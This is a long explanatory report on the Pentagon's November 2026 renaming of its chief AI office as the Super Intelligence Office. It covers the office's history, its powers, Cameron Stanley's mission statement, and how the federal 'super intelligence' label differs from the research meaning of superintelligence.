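# Cameron Stanley's "sovereign super intelligence" mission statement for the Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office

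## The office and the man who leads it

On 13 November 2026 the Pentagon renamed the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), its central office for data and artificial intelligence, as the Super Intelligence Office (SIO). Its head, Cameron Stanley, said the office had "moved beyond experimental prototypes" and would use "sovereign Super Intelligence" for military superiority in every domain, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

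The office's new name follows from a September 2026 presidential order that has federal agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Its existing programmes and partnerships continued unchanged. The administration also calls the Pentagon the Department of War, but its legal name is still the Department of Defense, and only Congress can formally change that, as Vincent (2026) noted in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. How much Stanley's statement reveals about the military's plans for AI depends first on what his office does and how much it can decide.

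Three of its systems come up repeatedly. Maven Smart System, which the office oversees, is Palantir's software for command, intelligence and targeting. GenAI.mil is a portal through which Pentagon staff use commercial AI models for unclassified work. The War Data Platform is the department's shared system for storing and analysing its data.

The Pentagon wants GenAI.mil to offer frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build them. The Super Intelligence Office is closer to a buyer and distributor of these models than to a rival laboratory. Before the renaming, the CDAO's *Organization* page described its approach as taking advanced AI from the private sector and adapting it for defence.

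### From the Joint AI Center to Research and Engineering

The office's place in the hierarchy has changed twice since 2018, and people inside and outside the Pentagon have read each change as a sign of how seriously its leaders take AI. The office began as the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the department set up in June 2018 under its Chief Information Officer. The center was responsible for coordinating AI projects worth more than $15 million a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). It was also meant to run some large projects of its own, in areas such as disaster relief, troops' health and predicting when equipment will need maintenance.

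In December 2021 Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks ordered the creation of a successor, the CDAO, that would report directly to her. This gave it a higher standing than the center, because the deputy secretary usually runs the department day to day. The new office absorbed the center, the Defense Digital Service (a team of software specialists), the Chief Data Officer's staff, and two programmes called Advana and Maven. It reached full operating capability in 2022, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg orders major shakeup in Pentagon's AI enterprise*.

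The CDAO also held some of the powers over policy, research and procurement that the Pentagon normally divides among three under secretaries, as Breaking Defense noted in *Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it's 'demoting AI'* (2025). In June 2024 key policy documents were still in draft, and the DoD Office of Inspector General found that the rest of the department had no clear definition of the office's role. The charter did not appear until that November.

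The reporting line changed again nine months later, on 14 August 2025, when Hicks's successor, Steve Feinberg, gave "authority, direction, and control" of the CDAO to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Emil Michael. In a memo that DefenseScoop obtained, Feinberg said he wanted to put AI strategy, development and use under one official, link research more closely to deployment, and settle who would look after Advana and Maven in the long run. He also asked Michael to propose changes to the new charter. Many of the CDAO's senior leaders and technical staff had left in the preceding months.

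Critics saw the move as a demotion. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded the Joint AI Center, told Breaking Defense that moving an office away from the secretary or deputy secretary signals to the force that the office's work is not a priority, whatever the intent. The Congressional Research Service, which seldom takes sides, called the move "an effective demotion".

Radha Plumb, a former head of the office, and Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon policy official, made the most detailed case against the move in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (2025). They argued that it would cause delays, because the office's policies and tools would now have to pass through the ordinary administrative and budget process, which had held AI back before. They also argued that if AI sat inside the research directorate, commanders would conclude that it was still research.

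Plumb and Horowitz made their predictions a week after the event, and Plumb was naturally attached to the old arrangement. But there was a precedent in the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military and had once reported to the same under secretary. Senior defence officials reportedly said that this had "impeded its influence", and Congress later required the unit's director to report directly to the secretary. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress might consider the same requirement for the CDAO.

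Stanley's deputy, Andrew Mapes, argues that the opposite happened. In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), he said that the move had made AI "more prominent" and freed the office to work faster. He gave the modest example that the CDAO no longer had to maintain its own business office and could concentrate on delivering tools. Mapes also works for Michael, so he was unlikely to call the arrangement a mistake.

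Still, on one point events have supported Mapes more than the critics, who feared that the CDAO would be buried in a quiet research directorate. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that put the CDAO at the centre of seven priority projects, with monthly progress reports to both Michael and the deputy secretary. Hegseth also made Michael the department's single chief technology officer and said that Michael would report to him in person every day, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rolls out major reforms of R&D, AI*. The directorate has become powerful, and the office has gained from Michael's standing.

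The CDAO has still lost independence, because its disputes now go to Michael first. Shanahan, commenting on the January changes, liked the idea of alignment but predicted friction over unclear boundaries between Michael's office, the CDAO and neighbouring offices. The claim that the realignment itself sped up work rests mostly on the word of the people running it, because nobody can say how fast the CDAO would have moved had it stayed under the deputy secretary.

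### Stanley's route to the job

Hegseth announced Stanley's appointment on 12 January 2026 in a speech at SpaceX's headquarters in Texas. MeriTalk (2026) reported that Stanley's predecessor, Douglas Matty, held the post only from April to December 2025, and that Mapes then filled in.

Stanley is a graduate of the US Air Force Academy who has spent much of his career getting new technology to troops. According to his official biography, the CDAO's *Cameron Stanley*, he ran the technology strategy division of JIEDDO, the Pentagon organisation that worked against roadside bombs. He also served as JIEDDO's senior representative in the United Kingdom and as science and technology adviser at US Southern Command, the headquarters for operations in Latin America.

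From 2021 to 2022 he led Project Maven, the Pentagon's pathfinder programme for getting AI algorithms into military use quickly. Maven Smart System is named after it. He then spent two years as chief data officer for the under secretary responsible for intelligence and security, and oversaw data policy across the defence intelligence agencies. He then left government to lead national security transformation at Amazon Web Services, the cloud-computing company.

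These jobs gave Stanley experience in fielding tools rather than in AI research. Fielding means finding a tool that works, getting the data it needs and pushing it through a bureaucracy. He has worked for years on the gap between a working trial and a tool in daily use, so "beyond experimental prototypes" is a natural phrase for him. His background also gives him a reason to want the gap closed, or to want people to think that it is closing.

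### What the office can and cannot decide

The fullest account of the office's powers is its charter, the Department of Defense's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024). It predates the move under Michael, and in its text the head of the office still reports directly to the secretary. With that caveat, the powers are considerable. The head of the office can:

- write department-wide policy on data and AI, after consulting the other parts of the department that it affects
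- choose AI tools that meet a common need and spread them across the department
- exercise the purchasing powers of an agency head for certain acquisitions
- lead policy on AI assurance, which covers whether systems are reliable and responsibly used, and develop methods for testing them
- chair a council that settles disputes over the adoption of data and AI tools

Hegseth added to this list in the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026). The office can now direct the release of any department data to users with the right clearance and a valid purpose, within security guidelines. Anyone who denies one of its data requests has seven days to justify the refusal to Michael, who can resolve the dispute or refer it to the deputy secretary. This may be the office's most effective power, because an AI system is of little use without data and military organisations tend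 to guard theirs. Hegseth also told the office to track and rank AI projects across the department by speed and impact, and to design the usage measures that will help determine which ones get more money.

Under the charter, however, Stanley has direct control only over his own organisation, not the armed services. If one of his policies assigns a task to Army, Navy or Air Force officials, the assignment has to go through the civilian secretary who heads that service. A policy that gives work to the combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations, has to be coordinated with the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Stanley's office informs the Chief Information Officer on technology budgets, but the Chief Information Officer certifies them. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board", which Hegseth told Michael to set up, has the power to waive the department's internal rules when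 they slow an AI project down.

Delivery also stays largely with others. Program offices and acquisition portfolios, the teams that manage and buy particular weapons and systems, keep ownership of it, according to AFACPO's *January 9 memoranda set new direction for innovation data and artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary on a website that hosts copies of the January memos. A former official told Breaking Defense in 2025 that every service already had its own AI organisation.

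Suppose the Navy runs its own software for predicting engine failures and Stanley thinks a shared tool would do better. He can offer the Navy that tool, demand the engine data, and place the Navy's project near the bottom of his monthly ranking, which may eventually reduce its funding. He cannot order the Navy to switch. For that he would need Michael, Feinberg or Hegseth, or a Navy secretary who agreed with him. Stanley therefore needs considerable help from people he does not command to keep a pledge of superiority "across every domain".

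### Prototypes and programs of record

The military builds or buys a prototype to find out whether an idea works. The funding ends with the trial unless someone finds more. A program of record has its own approved requirement (a formal account of what the military needs the system to do) and a continuing budget line. It can still fail or lose its funding, but it doesn't need a new sponsor each time a trial ends.

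Many military AI projects have stalled between pilot and wide deployment. In August 2025, Plumb and Horowitz described a department with impressive pilot results that would not scale, and said that it remained in "experimentation mode" in its new contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic. Their example of success was a CDAO-led effort to modernise military operations centres so that commanders could absorb and act on large amounts of data. It reached a first usable version in eighteen months and was deployed globally six months later. Such projects can therefore scale, though Plumb and Horowitz attributed that success to changing working methods along with the technology.

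Stanley attributes its rarity to the Pentagon's buying system. GovCIO Media's *DOW Restructures AI Enterprise to Accelerate Battlefield Innovation* reports that he told a Washington audience in 2026 that the system was made for aircraft carriers, which take a decade, and not for AI that should be ready in six months.

The office's own systems show that wide use doesn't guarantee a permanent place in the budget. Advana began in 2019 as the comptroller's attempt to combine incompatible financial databases for an audit. Officials kept finding new uses for it, and it grew into the department's biggest data platform, until it began to strain under the load. In January 2026 Feinberg split it up and turned its core into the War Data Platform. His order, the Department of War's *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (2026), did not make the new platform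 a program of record. It called for a recommendation on whether to do so, "if warranted", within 270 days of the platform and its financial counterpart becoming fully operational.

Maven Smart System is further along. Pentagon leaders have directed that it become a program of record, and Vincent reported that the directive helped drive a surge in adoption and investment during 2026. Large numbers of people rely on both systems, so neither is still experimental in practice, but the January order left the War Data Platform's budgetary future open.

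## What the statement and the office's website say

The Pentagon's release of 13 November is roughly 300 words long, and three sentences of it are Stanley's. He first calls the new name a "clear signal" of where the department is going, then says that "we have moved beyond experimental prototypes". His third sentence gives the office's mission, which is to use "the full power of sovereign Super Intelligence" for "decisive military superiority across every domain". The rest of the release, which Soldier Systems' *Archive for the 'AI / ML' Category* (2026) reproduces in full, covers a logo, a web address and some social media accounts, and ends by briefly describing an office that wants an "SI-First" military.

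Much of this was similar to what Stanley, Mapes and Hegseth had been saying about "AI" throughout 2026, so comparing each phrase with their earlier statements helps show what is new.

### Old claims and new words

The Pentagon's use of the term "super intelligence" is not very informative, because it had little choice. The Pentagon said the rebrand "follows President Trump's executive direction", and other parts of the government were making the same change. Simkins (2026) reported in *A 'super' rebrand* that in October the Navy became one of the first services to mandate the new term. That same month, the Naval Academy announced a school for super intelligence, computing and robotics. According to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026), the Treasury and the departments of State, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs renamed their chief AI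 officers chief SI officers. It would be odd to infer from a new job title that Veterans Affairs has a new technical strategy, and the same caution applies to the Pentagon.

Dropping "Chief Digital" from the name does look deliberate, since a mechanical swap of words would have produced "Chief Digital and Super Intelligence Office". On AI.mil, its website before the renaming, the CDAO described its mission as speeding up the adoption of "data, analytics, and artificial intelligence". In the release, the office's job is to put "SI tools in the hands of warfighters at speed and scale". That description leaves out data and analytics, although the War Data Platform is still one of the two programmes the release mentions. The Pentagon may just have wanted a shorter name. If the change means more than that, it suggests that the office wants to be seen more as the department's AI office and less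 as the manager of its databases.

The claim about prototypes predates the new name by at least seven months. In April 2026 Mapes told an intelligence symposium that the office was moving beyond its early pilots and limited experiments to reach more users, according to AFCEA's *Promoting Faith in AI for National Security*. A month later, Stanley told a House subcommittee in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that the war with Iran had made the question "not whether it works, but rather how it can be scaled" to more than three million users.

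That claim was more careful than the one in November, because in May Stanley still treated scaling as a problem to solve. "Beyond experimental prototypes" does not accurately describe the whole office. Two of the seven priority projects the CDAO listed in September were openly experimental. Agent Network was for "AI agent development and experimentation" in managing battles, and Swarm Forge was a competition to discover and test new ways of fighting with AI, including swarms of drones. When Hegseth's AI strategy came out in January, the Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance* said the strategy would "unleash experimentation".

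An office that buys technology which changes every few months ought to keep experimenting, but this means Stanley's sentence can only be true of particular systems. The obvious candidates are Maven Smart System and GenAI.mil.

Stanley also doesn't think a program of record is the natural next step after a prototype. He told the subcommittee in May that traditional programs of record were "built for scale" but not for speed, and that in the years before Project Maven they had too often delivered tools that were obsolete on arrival. He presented the seven priority projects as a way to get both scale and speed. He has not given up on programs of record, though, since Maven Smart System is still due to become one.

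"Sovereign" is the least familiar word in the statement. It does not appear in the mission text that the CDAO had on AI.mil, but Stanley had used it in May when he told Congress about a plan for national computing centres of 100 megawatts or more. He called them the "brains" of "our sovereign infrastructure", where the government could train very large models on classified data. By November, the word had gone from describing buildings and machines to describing the intelligence itself. That is a larger claim if Stanley chose the word with care, because a government can own a data centre and still run a company's model inside it. The release does not define the word, so it is unclear whether he meant the larger claim.

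The promise about "every domain" (in military usage, land, sea, air, space and cyberspace) has a clear precedent. In January Hegseth said that the military would become "an AI-first warfighting force across all domains", in remarks that Intelligent CIO North America printed. "SI-First" differs from "AI-first" by one letter. "Superiority" is, if anything, a slightly weaker claim than "AI Dominance", which appeared at the top of the CDAO's home page in April.

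The office's stated purpose did change, though. On AI.mil, the aim of adopting AI was "decision advantage", which roughly means that American commanders understand a situation and act on it before their opponents can. An office that supplies software can plausibly deliver that. The new aim, military superiority, also depends on ships, munitions, training and allies, so the new wording makes Stanley's mission sound much bigger without giving him any more means to achieve it.

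The release has no equivalent for some of the older language. In a passage on trust, the CDAO had written that technology is "useless without trust", that its systems should be "secure and responsible", and that people should be "the ultimate decision-makers". The absence of this language is weak evidence of a change in policy, because readers wouldn't expect a press release about a new logo to set out a policy on human control, and Mapes was still stressing the need for a human in the loop in April.

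### What the Pentagon promised and what it left out

The release lists four items under the heading "What's New": the name, the logo, the website and the social media accounts. It announces no new programme and no budget. The only timing it gives is for the renaming, which will reach the department's digital systems, applications and component headquarters "over the coming weeks".

GenAI.mil is also missing, which is odd because it is the product most Pentagon staff are likely to have come across. Stanley had told Congress in May that it had more than 1.2 million users.

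The Pentagon promised that existing programmes, solicitations (its formal requests for bids from industry) and partnerships would "continue uninterrupted under the new banner". A software company that had been preparing a bid for the CDAO in early November would now find the paperwork at SI.mil and put a different name on the cover, but nothing in the release suggests it would need to change anything else in its bid. Military AI reported that the Pentagon had said the rebrand changes "the name, not the mission", but those words are not in the release. There, the Pentagon promised only that programmes and contracts would continue, which does not rule out a change of mission.

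The gaps matter more because the Pentagon has been specific about its other AI plans. In January Hegseth's AI strategy came with seven named projects and monthly progress reports. In May Stanley described three tiers of computing centres to Congress, including how much power each would draw and what each would be used for. The smallest were to be self-contained units of up to one megawatt that could travel by truck or ship and work without a network connection. In November officials described only a change of name, though they evidently know how to describe a change in the office's work when they want to announce one.

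### The missing names on SI.mil

The office kept revising its website after the announcement. In September, the CDAO's *Leadership* page had biographies of nine officials, including the directors of Maven Smart System and the War Data Platform, and the deputies responsible for warfighting, intelligence, policy and everyday business tools. Vincent found that by 24 November the leadership page on SI.mil listed only Stanley and Mapes.

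Vincent asked the Pentagon who was now running Maven. Spokespersons declined to confirm a director or describe the office's other senior positions, and did not provide an updated account of how the office was organised. In September the director had been Colonel Molly Solsbury, an Army intelligence officer. A single anonymous source told Vincent that Solsbury no longer held the job and that several other senior roles were empty. The Pentagon would not confirm Solsbury's current role.

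The critics are mostly concerned about accountability. Savan Kong, the Defense Department's first chief experience officer, who now runs an AI start-up, accepted that new teams reorganise, but said that "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail". Kong and others told Vincent that companies, Congress and the troops who rely on the office's tools need to know who is responsible for those tools. Kong added that removing such information makes a hard transition harder.

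A former military official said that secrecy creates a real risk that people will misuse or misapply AI, given how deeply Maven is now embedded in military networks. That argument is incomplete. A name on a web page gives a congressional committee, or an officer who has found a fault, a particular person to ask, but it does not stop anyone from misusing a targeting tool.

The Pentagon has not answered this case on its merits. The site was still changing in late November, so the Pentagon could say that the names may come back. It could also argue that publishing the names of people who run wartime systems puts them at risk. But that would be hard to reconcile with the office's recent practice, because Solsbury's biography had listed service with Delta Force and the Joint Special Operations Command.

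The dispute also bears on whether AI is moving out of trials. Because Stanley cannot order the services to adopt a shared tool, someone has to persuade them and then help them fit it into their own systems. According to the September biography, Solsbury's job was to work with the services on expanding and integrating Maven. If the post is vacant, the office lacks the person responsible for getting the whole military to use its best-known system. A vacancy of many months, unlike one of a few weeks, would be hard to reconcile with a claim that the experimental stage is over.

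### Four readings

Stanley's three sentences can be read in at least four ways, and more than one reading can be true at once. The readings lead to different expectations about what contracts, budgets and records of use should contain.

The most mundane reading is that Stanley was complying with an order. The president told agencies to change a term, the Pentagon changed it, and the head of the office supplied a quotation that made the change sound purposeful. If so, budget lines and contracts from before September should continue with little change except the name. Otherwise unrelated agencies should also adopt the same vocabulary at about the same time, which has already happened. New money or legal powers accompanying the name would count against this reading. Even if this reading is right, it explains only the words "Super Intelligence", since no one ordered Stanley to say "sovereign"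 or mention prototypes.

Stanley may also have meant his remark about prototypes literally, that the Pentagon is moving from trials to mass use. He had been making this case for months. In September he said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" separate data-analysis systems and that GenAI.mil was giving staff access to real frontier models, Defense One (2026) reported. The remark about replacement is more telling, because people can try a new tool and go back to their spreadsheets, but they have to use the new system once the old one is gone.

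On this reading, the tools should have regular use as well as large numbers of accounts. The services should be retiring older software and paying for its replacements out of continuing budgets. Tests should show that the tools work for ordinary units without a team of engineers standing by. Most of this should have been under way before November, since a new name cannot have caused it. If the Pentagon could show only sign-up figures and money that its leaders had to find again each year, the claim would look premature.

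The office's name may not mean that the Pentagon plans to obtain superintelligence in the research sense, a system far better than the best humans in virtually every field. Stanley did tell Congress that the planned computing centres would allow the government to train "the largest, most complex foundational AI models", which gives the literal reading some support. But earlier in the same testimony he said that the department must "leverage – not compete with – commercial innovation", and that his office must not try to outspend private industry. Vincent pointed out that the government's new term marks no technical milestone. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate.

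A real plan for superintelligence would leave evidence. Somebody would have to define the target and decide how to tell when a system had reached it. The office now mostly has people who deploy models, so it would need researchers who build them and a budget large enough for training. If the Pentagon meant to buy superintelligence instead, it should have agreements for early access to the laboratories' unreleased systems. Part of such a plan could be secret, so a lack of evidence in public documents would not be conclusive, but it would be difficult to keep all of it out of the budgets that Congress votes on.

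The remaining possibility is that "sovereign" means the Pentagon wants more control over the companies that supply its AI. Hegseth complained in January about models that "won't allow you to fight wars" and said the department would not use them, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Stanley raised the risk of physical attack. He told Congress that Iran had fired drones and missiles at commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and he presented government computing centres on federal land as part of the answer.

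If the Pentagon's aim is control, its contracts should reflect that. The Pentagon should be insisting on the right to use a model for any lawful purpose and to run it on machines that the supplier cannot switch off. It should also be keeping the models it has adapted with its own data, and designing its systems so that it can replace one company's model with another's. If its contracts instead let suppliers set the limits of military use, or tie Maven more tightly to Palantir, "sovereign" would describe only an aspiration.

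## What "super intelligence" means in federal law and in research

The phrase "super intelligence" had two meanings by the time Stanley used it. Researchers had long used it, usually as one word, for a system far more capable than the best humans. Since September 2026, federal agencies have used "super intelligence" (two words, or SI for short) for everything that US law defines as artificial intelligence, including much ordinary statistical software. Stanley's mission is close to routine if the phrase has its federal meaning, though it would be astonishing in the researchers' sense.

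### From a UN speech to an executive order

President Trump announced the new term in his speech to the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026. He said the word "artificial" made the technology "sound fake and it is not fake", so US documents would say "super" from then on (Walker 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*). In the same speech, he dismissed warnings that AI could kill everyone and rejected international control of it. Axios, which published Walker's report, asked the White House whether Trump had meant to refer to the existing research concept and got no immediate reply.

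Trump had been looking for a new name for AI for several days, while protests over data centres and worries about jobs were growing. He had asked his Truth Social followers to vote on alternatives, and "superior intelligence" won at least one of those polls, according to Walker. After the speech, he asked them to choose between "super" and "superior". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that "super" won 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes and that the order cites no other consultation.

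That poll had no option to keep the old name. When the polling company YouGov asked which term was better, 53 percent of respondents chose "artificial intelligence" and 9 percent chose "super intelligence". YouGov's figures are the better guide to public opinion, because the Truth Social voters were people who follow Trump and chose to vote.

On 29 September Trump signed the renaming order, Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). Technology executives attended a White House summit that day, and leaders from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) described the label as part of an effort to repair AI's image. Leaders in Washington and Silicon Valley feared that public hostility would slow AI down. Nvidia's chief executive,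 Jensen Huang, had already begun calling data centres "super intelligence factories".

A name that politicians choose for public relations can still be accurate, but its origin makes it weak evidence about the technology.

### What the order covers

An executive order now requires federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in their letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Statutes still use "artificial intelligence" because a president cannot amend statutes. Existing regulations, contracts and grants also keep their wording unless they are changed separately. In *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the law firm Wiley concluded that the order changes federal terminology but not the range of technologies that federal law covers.

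A company that signed a contract in June 2026 to supply the Pentagon with "AI" software would still have a contract for AI software. The next solicitation it answers may be for "SI" software, since Wiley expected the new term to spread into procurement documents, and the company could offer the same product. Anyone comparing the Pentagon's plans from before and after September has to search for both terms to avoid mistaking a continuing programme for a cancelled one and a new one.

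Dickey (2026), in *AI by any other name?*, similarly warned privacy and AI governance specialists that they will have to work with two vocabularies, which will sometimes mean the same thing in law and sometimes not. Wiley pointed out that state laws, international standards and companies' own compliance rules may keep using "AI". This inconsistency is inconvenient for lawyers but provides no information about military strategy.

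Trump's order takes its definition of artificial intelligence from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, at section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code. The Act defines it as a machine-based system that can, for objectives that humans have defined, make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Under the statute, such systems use inputs from machines and people to perceive an environment, turn what they perceive into models through automated analysis, and use the models to formulate options for information or action. The definition sets no minimum level of ability and makes no comparison with human beings.

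Trump also gave Michael Kratsios, his science and technology adviser, 60 days to propose a more permanent definition for Congress to enact. The proposal had to cover possible changes to the references to AI in existing statutes and any further executive action. The deadline was 28 November, and it is unclear whether Kratsios met it. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, still gave the borrowed definition on 6 December. Kratsios may have submitted a draft that the White House has not published.

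Kratsios could move the existing definition under the new name, which would make the relabelling permanent and change little else. Or he could write a narrower definition with a capability test, so that only the most advanced systems counted. The name of Stanley's office would then describe only part of its work, and somebody would have to decide which of its tools qualified.

Wiley's lawyers expected the proposal to build on a speech that Kratsios gave to the UN Security Council the day after Trump's speech. Kratsios argued against new international bodies that might constrain innovation, and described American work on testing models, coordinating cybersecurity and pursuing people who use the technology to do harm. The speech outlined a policy but gave little idea of how he would distinguish super intelligence from other software.

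### A spare-parts forecast as super intelligence

The present definition is broad enough to include the program in this made-up example. An Army depot stocks fuel pumps for a fleet of helicopters. A program finds from maintenance records that a pump fails about once every 500 flight hours. The fleet will fly 6,000 hours next quarter, so the program predicts 12 failures.

Failures come at random, though, and a depot with exactly 12 pumps would run short in about four quarters out of ten. The commander wants at least a 95 percent chance of having enough. The program uses the Poisson distribution, a nineteenth-century formula for the number of random events in a given period, to calculate that 17 pumps would give a chance of just under 94 percent and 18 would give about 96 percent. The depot already has seven pumps, so the program recommends ordering 11.

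This program is super intelligence under the order. It runs on a machine and has an objective set by a person. It predicts 12 failures and recommends buying 11 pumps, and the recommendation influences a real environment when the pumps arrive. It also works the way the statute describes, since the maintenance records supply its information about the world, the failure rate is its model, and the suggested purchase is its option for action. A simpler rule that a clerk typed in by hand, such as "buy ten when five are left", would probably fall outside the definition, because the machine would have built no model from the data.

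Under the order's definition, Stanley's office will use the full power of sovereign machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people have set, to achieve decisive military superiority across every domain. That definition covers the fuel-pump program as well as a frontier model. Predicting when equipment would need maintenance was one of the projects the Pentagon had in mind when it set up the Joint AI Center in 2018, and by the order's definition it has had super intelligence for years.

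Stanley was not drafting a statute, and by "the full power" of a technology he probably meant its most capable forms. The substitution shows only that his office could do exactly what he said, using better forecasts and the commercial models it already distributes, without ever obtaining a system that a researcher would call superintelligent.

### What researchers mean by superintelligence

The research idea dates to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned that such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be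 the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to popularise the term with his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined a superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". It might think as people do but much faster, consist of many lesser minds that work together extremely well, or think better than people do. Bostrom explicitly excluded chess programs, even those that outplay people, because they are good only at chess.

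The chess example also applies to military software. A targeting system that found vehicles in satellite images better than any human analyst would be very valuable, but it would not be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition. It would also have to be better than people at nearly everything else, including diplomacy, medicine and writing software.

The legal definition depends on the kind of job a machine does, even if it does that job badly, while the research definition depends on how far the machine surpasses people and at how many things. The fuel-pump program easily meets the legal definition but falls far short of the research one.

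The industry still usually uses the term in its research sense. Giella found that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic define it in slightly different ways, but that it typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, used it in that sense when he wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. A week before the order, Croxton (2026) wrote in *'Super Intelligence'* that Trump's rebrand took over an existing term of art.

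This makes the research idea harder for people in government to discuss. Officials used to be able to write "AI" for the technology and "superintelligence" for something it might become. Now they have to use almost the same word for both, including the members of a Pentagon committee on advanced AI.

This kind of confusion is already possible in politics. In the first week of December, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. If a reader applied the order's definition, his proposed ban would cover the depot's fuel-pump program and any software children use in the competition the White House has launched for them to explore "super intelligence".

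### Whether the name fits the technology of 2026

In the order, Trump gave a technical reason for the change. He argued that the best current models go well beyond copying or automating "discrete aspects of human intelligence" and increasingly represent a new era as they improve. Stanciuc reported that an accompanying White House fact sheet also said the old name implies that the tools merely copy human thinking.

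The computer scientist John McCarthy used the term "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop at Dartmouth College. The proposal rested on the conjecture that a machine could be made to "simulate" any feature of intelligence. But a machine that proves a theorem no human has proved is not copying anyone's proof.

By late 2026 machines were doing that. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, saw a completely new construction in the proof. Results like this one count against the claim that the White House's language is empty.

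The same systems also had weaknesses that a competent professional would not have. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra, the OpenAI model it ranked second overall, guessed on 59 percent of the factual questions it could not answer correctly. AI in late 2026 was ahead of the best humans in some fields and behind ordinary experts in others, so it did not meet a definition that requires superiority in virtually all fields.

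Forecasters disagreed about how long that would remain true. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects fast progress, gave a 35 to 65 percent chance in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The researcher Ege Erdil was more cautious in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and put the median date for full automation at 2040.

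Even the faster forecast puts superintelligence in the future, which supports the experts who, in Terrill's account, consider the term more aspirational than accurate. But if the AI Futures Project is right, there is a serious chance that the term will be accurate in its research sense by the end of 2027.

Guy Zidkia, who runs the company mylo AI, defended the name on roughly these grounds, telling Giella that it does not create a new technological revolution but "acknowledges the direction of the one already underway". That is reasonable as a description of a trend, but people don't normally name a thing after what it may become. David Litt would have preferred a change in the opposite direction. His opinion article *Why Trump's Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters* (2026) argues that the language people share about AI already puts "far too much emphasis on intelligence,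 and far too little on artifice".

The White House's argument concerns only frontier systems, but the order renames the whole field, which is a bigger problem than the argument's timing. Even if Trump is right about the best models of 2026, "super intelligence" does not suit the fuel-pump program or an email spam filter. His reasoning would have matched his instruction if he had kept "AI" for the whole category and reserved "super intelligence" for the most capable systems.

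For the same reason, advances in frontier AI cannot settle what Stanley meant. A model that was superintelligent in Bostrom's sense would count as super intelligence under the order, but so would every less capable tool that Stanley's office already runs.

### Uneven use and open resistance

Trump has called people "the enemy" for still saying "artificial intelligence". Giella found that officials mostly use "super intelligence" instead, but that the websites of some leading departments use both terms. The State Department's page on Pax Silica, an initiative to strengthen the global AI supply chain, calls it the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times.

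The Department of Energy announced new research awards to "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science". Half of the 12 projects listed for its Office of Science have "AI" in their names, including AXIS (AI-extended Interfacial Separations).

Some of this inconsistency is normal after a renaming, and agencies have had only ten weeks to update their websites. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops voluntary standards for AI, posted a notice that it was still working the new term into its communications. The mixed pages show that staff treat "AI" and "SI" as interchangeable, which is also how the order defines them. The State Department, for example, does not seem to mean a more advanced technology in the first line of its Pax Silica page than in the rest of it.

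At the White House in September, some executives still said "AI" in front of the president. Elon Musk caught himself and switched to "SI", while Huang slipped once and promised, "I am going to get good at this." No company representative would comment on the record to Lawler. Some said privately that they supported the change and would use the new term when they met the president or worked with the federal government, while others did not expect it to catch on elsewhere. A Pentagon supplier may therefore advertise a product as "SI" only because of who its customer is.

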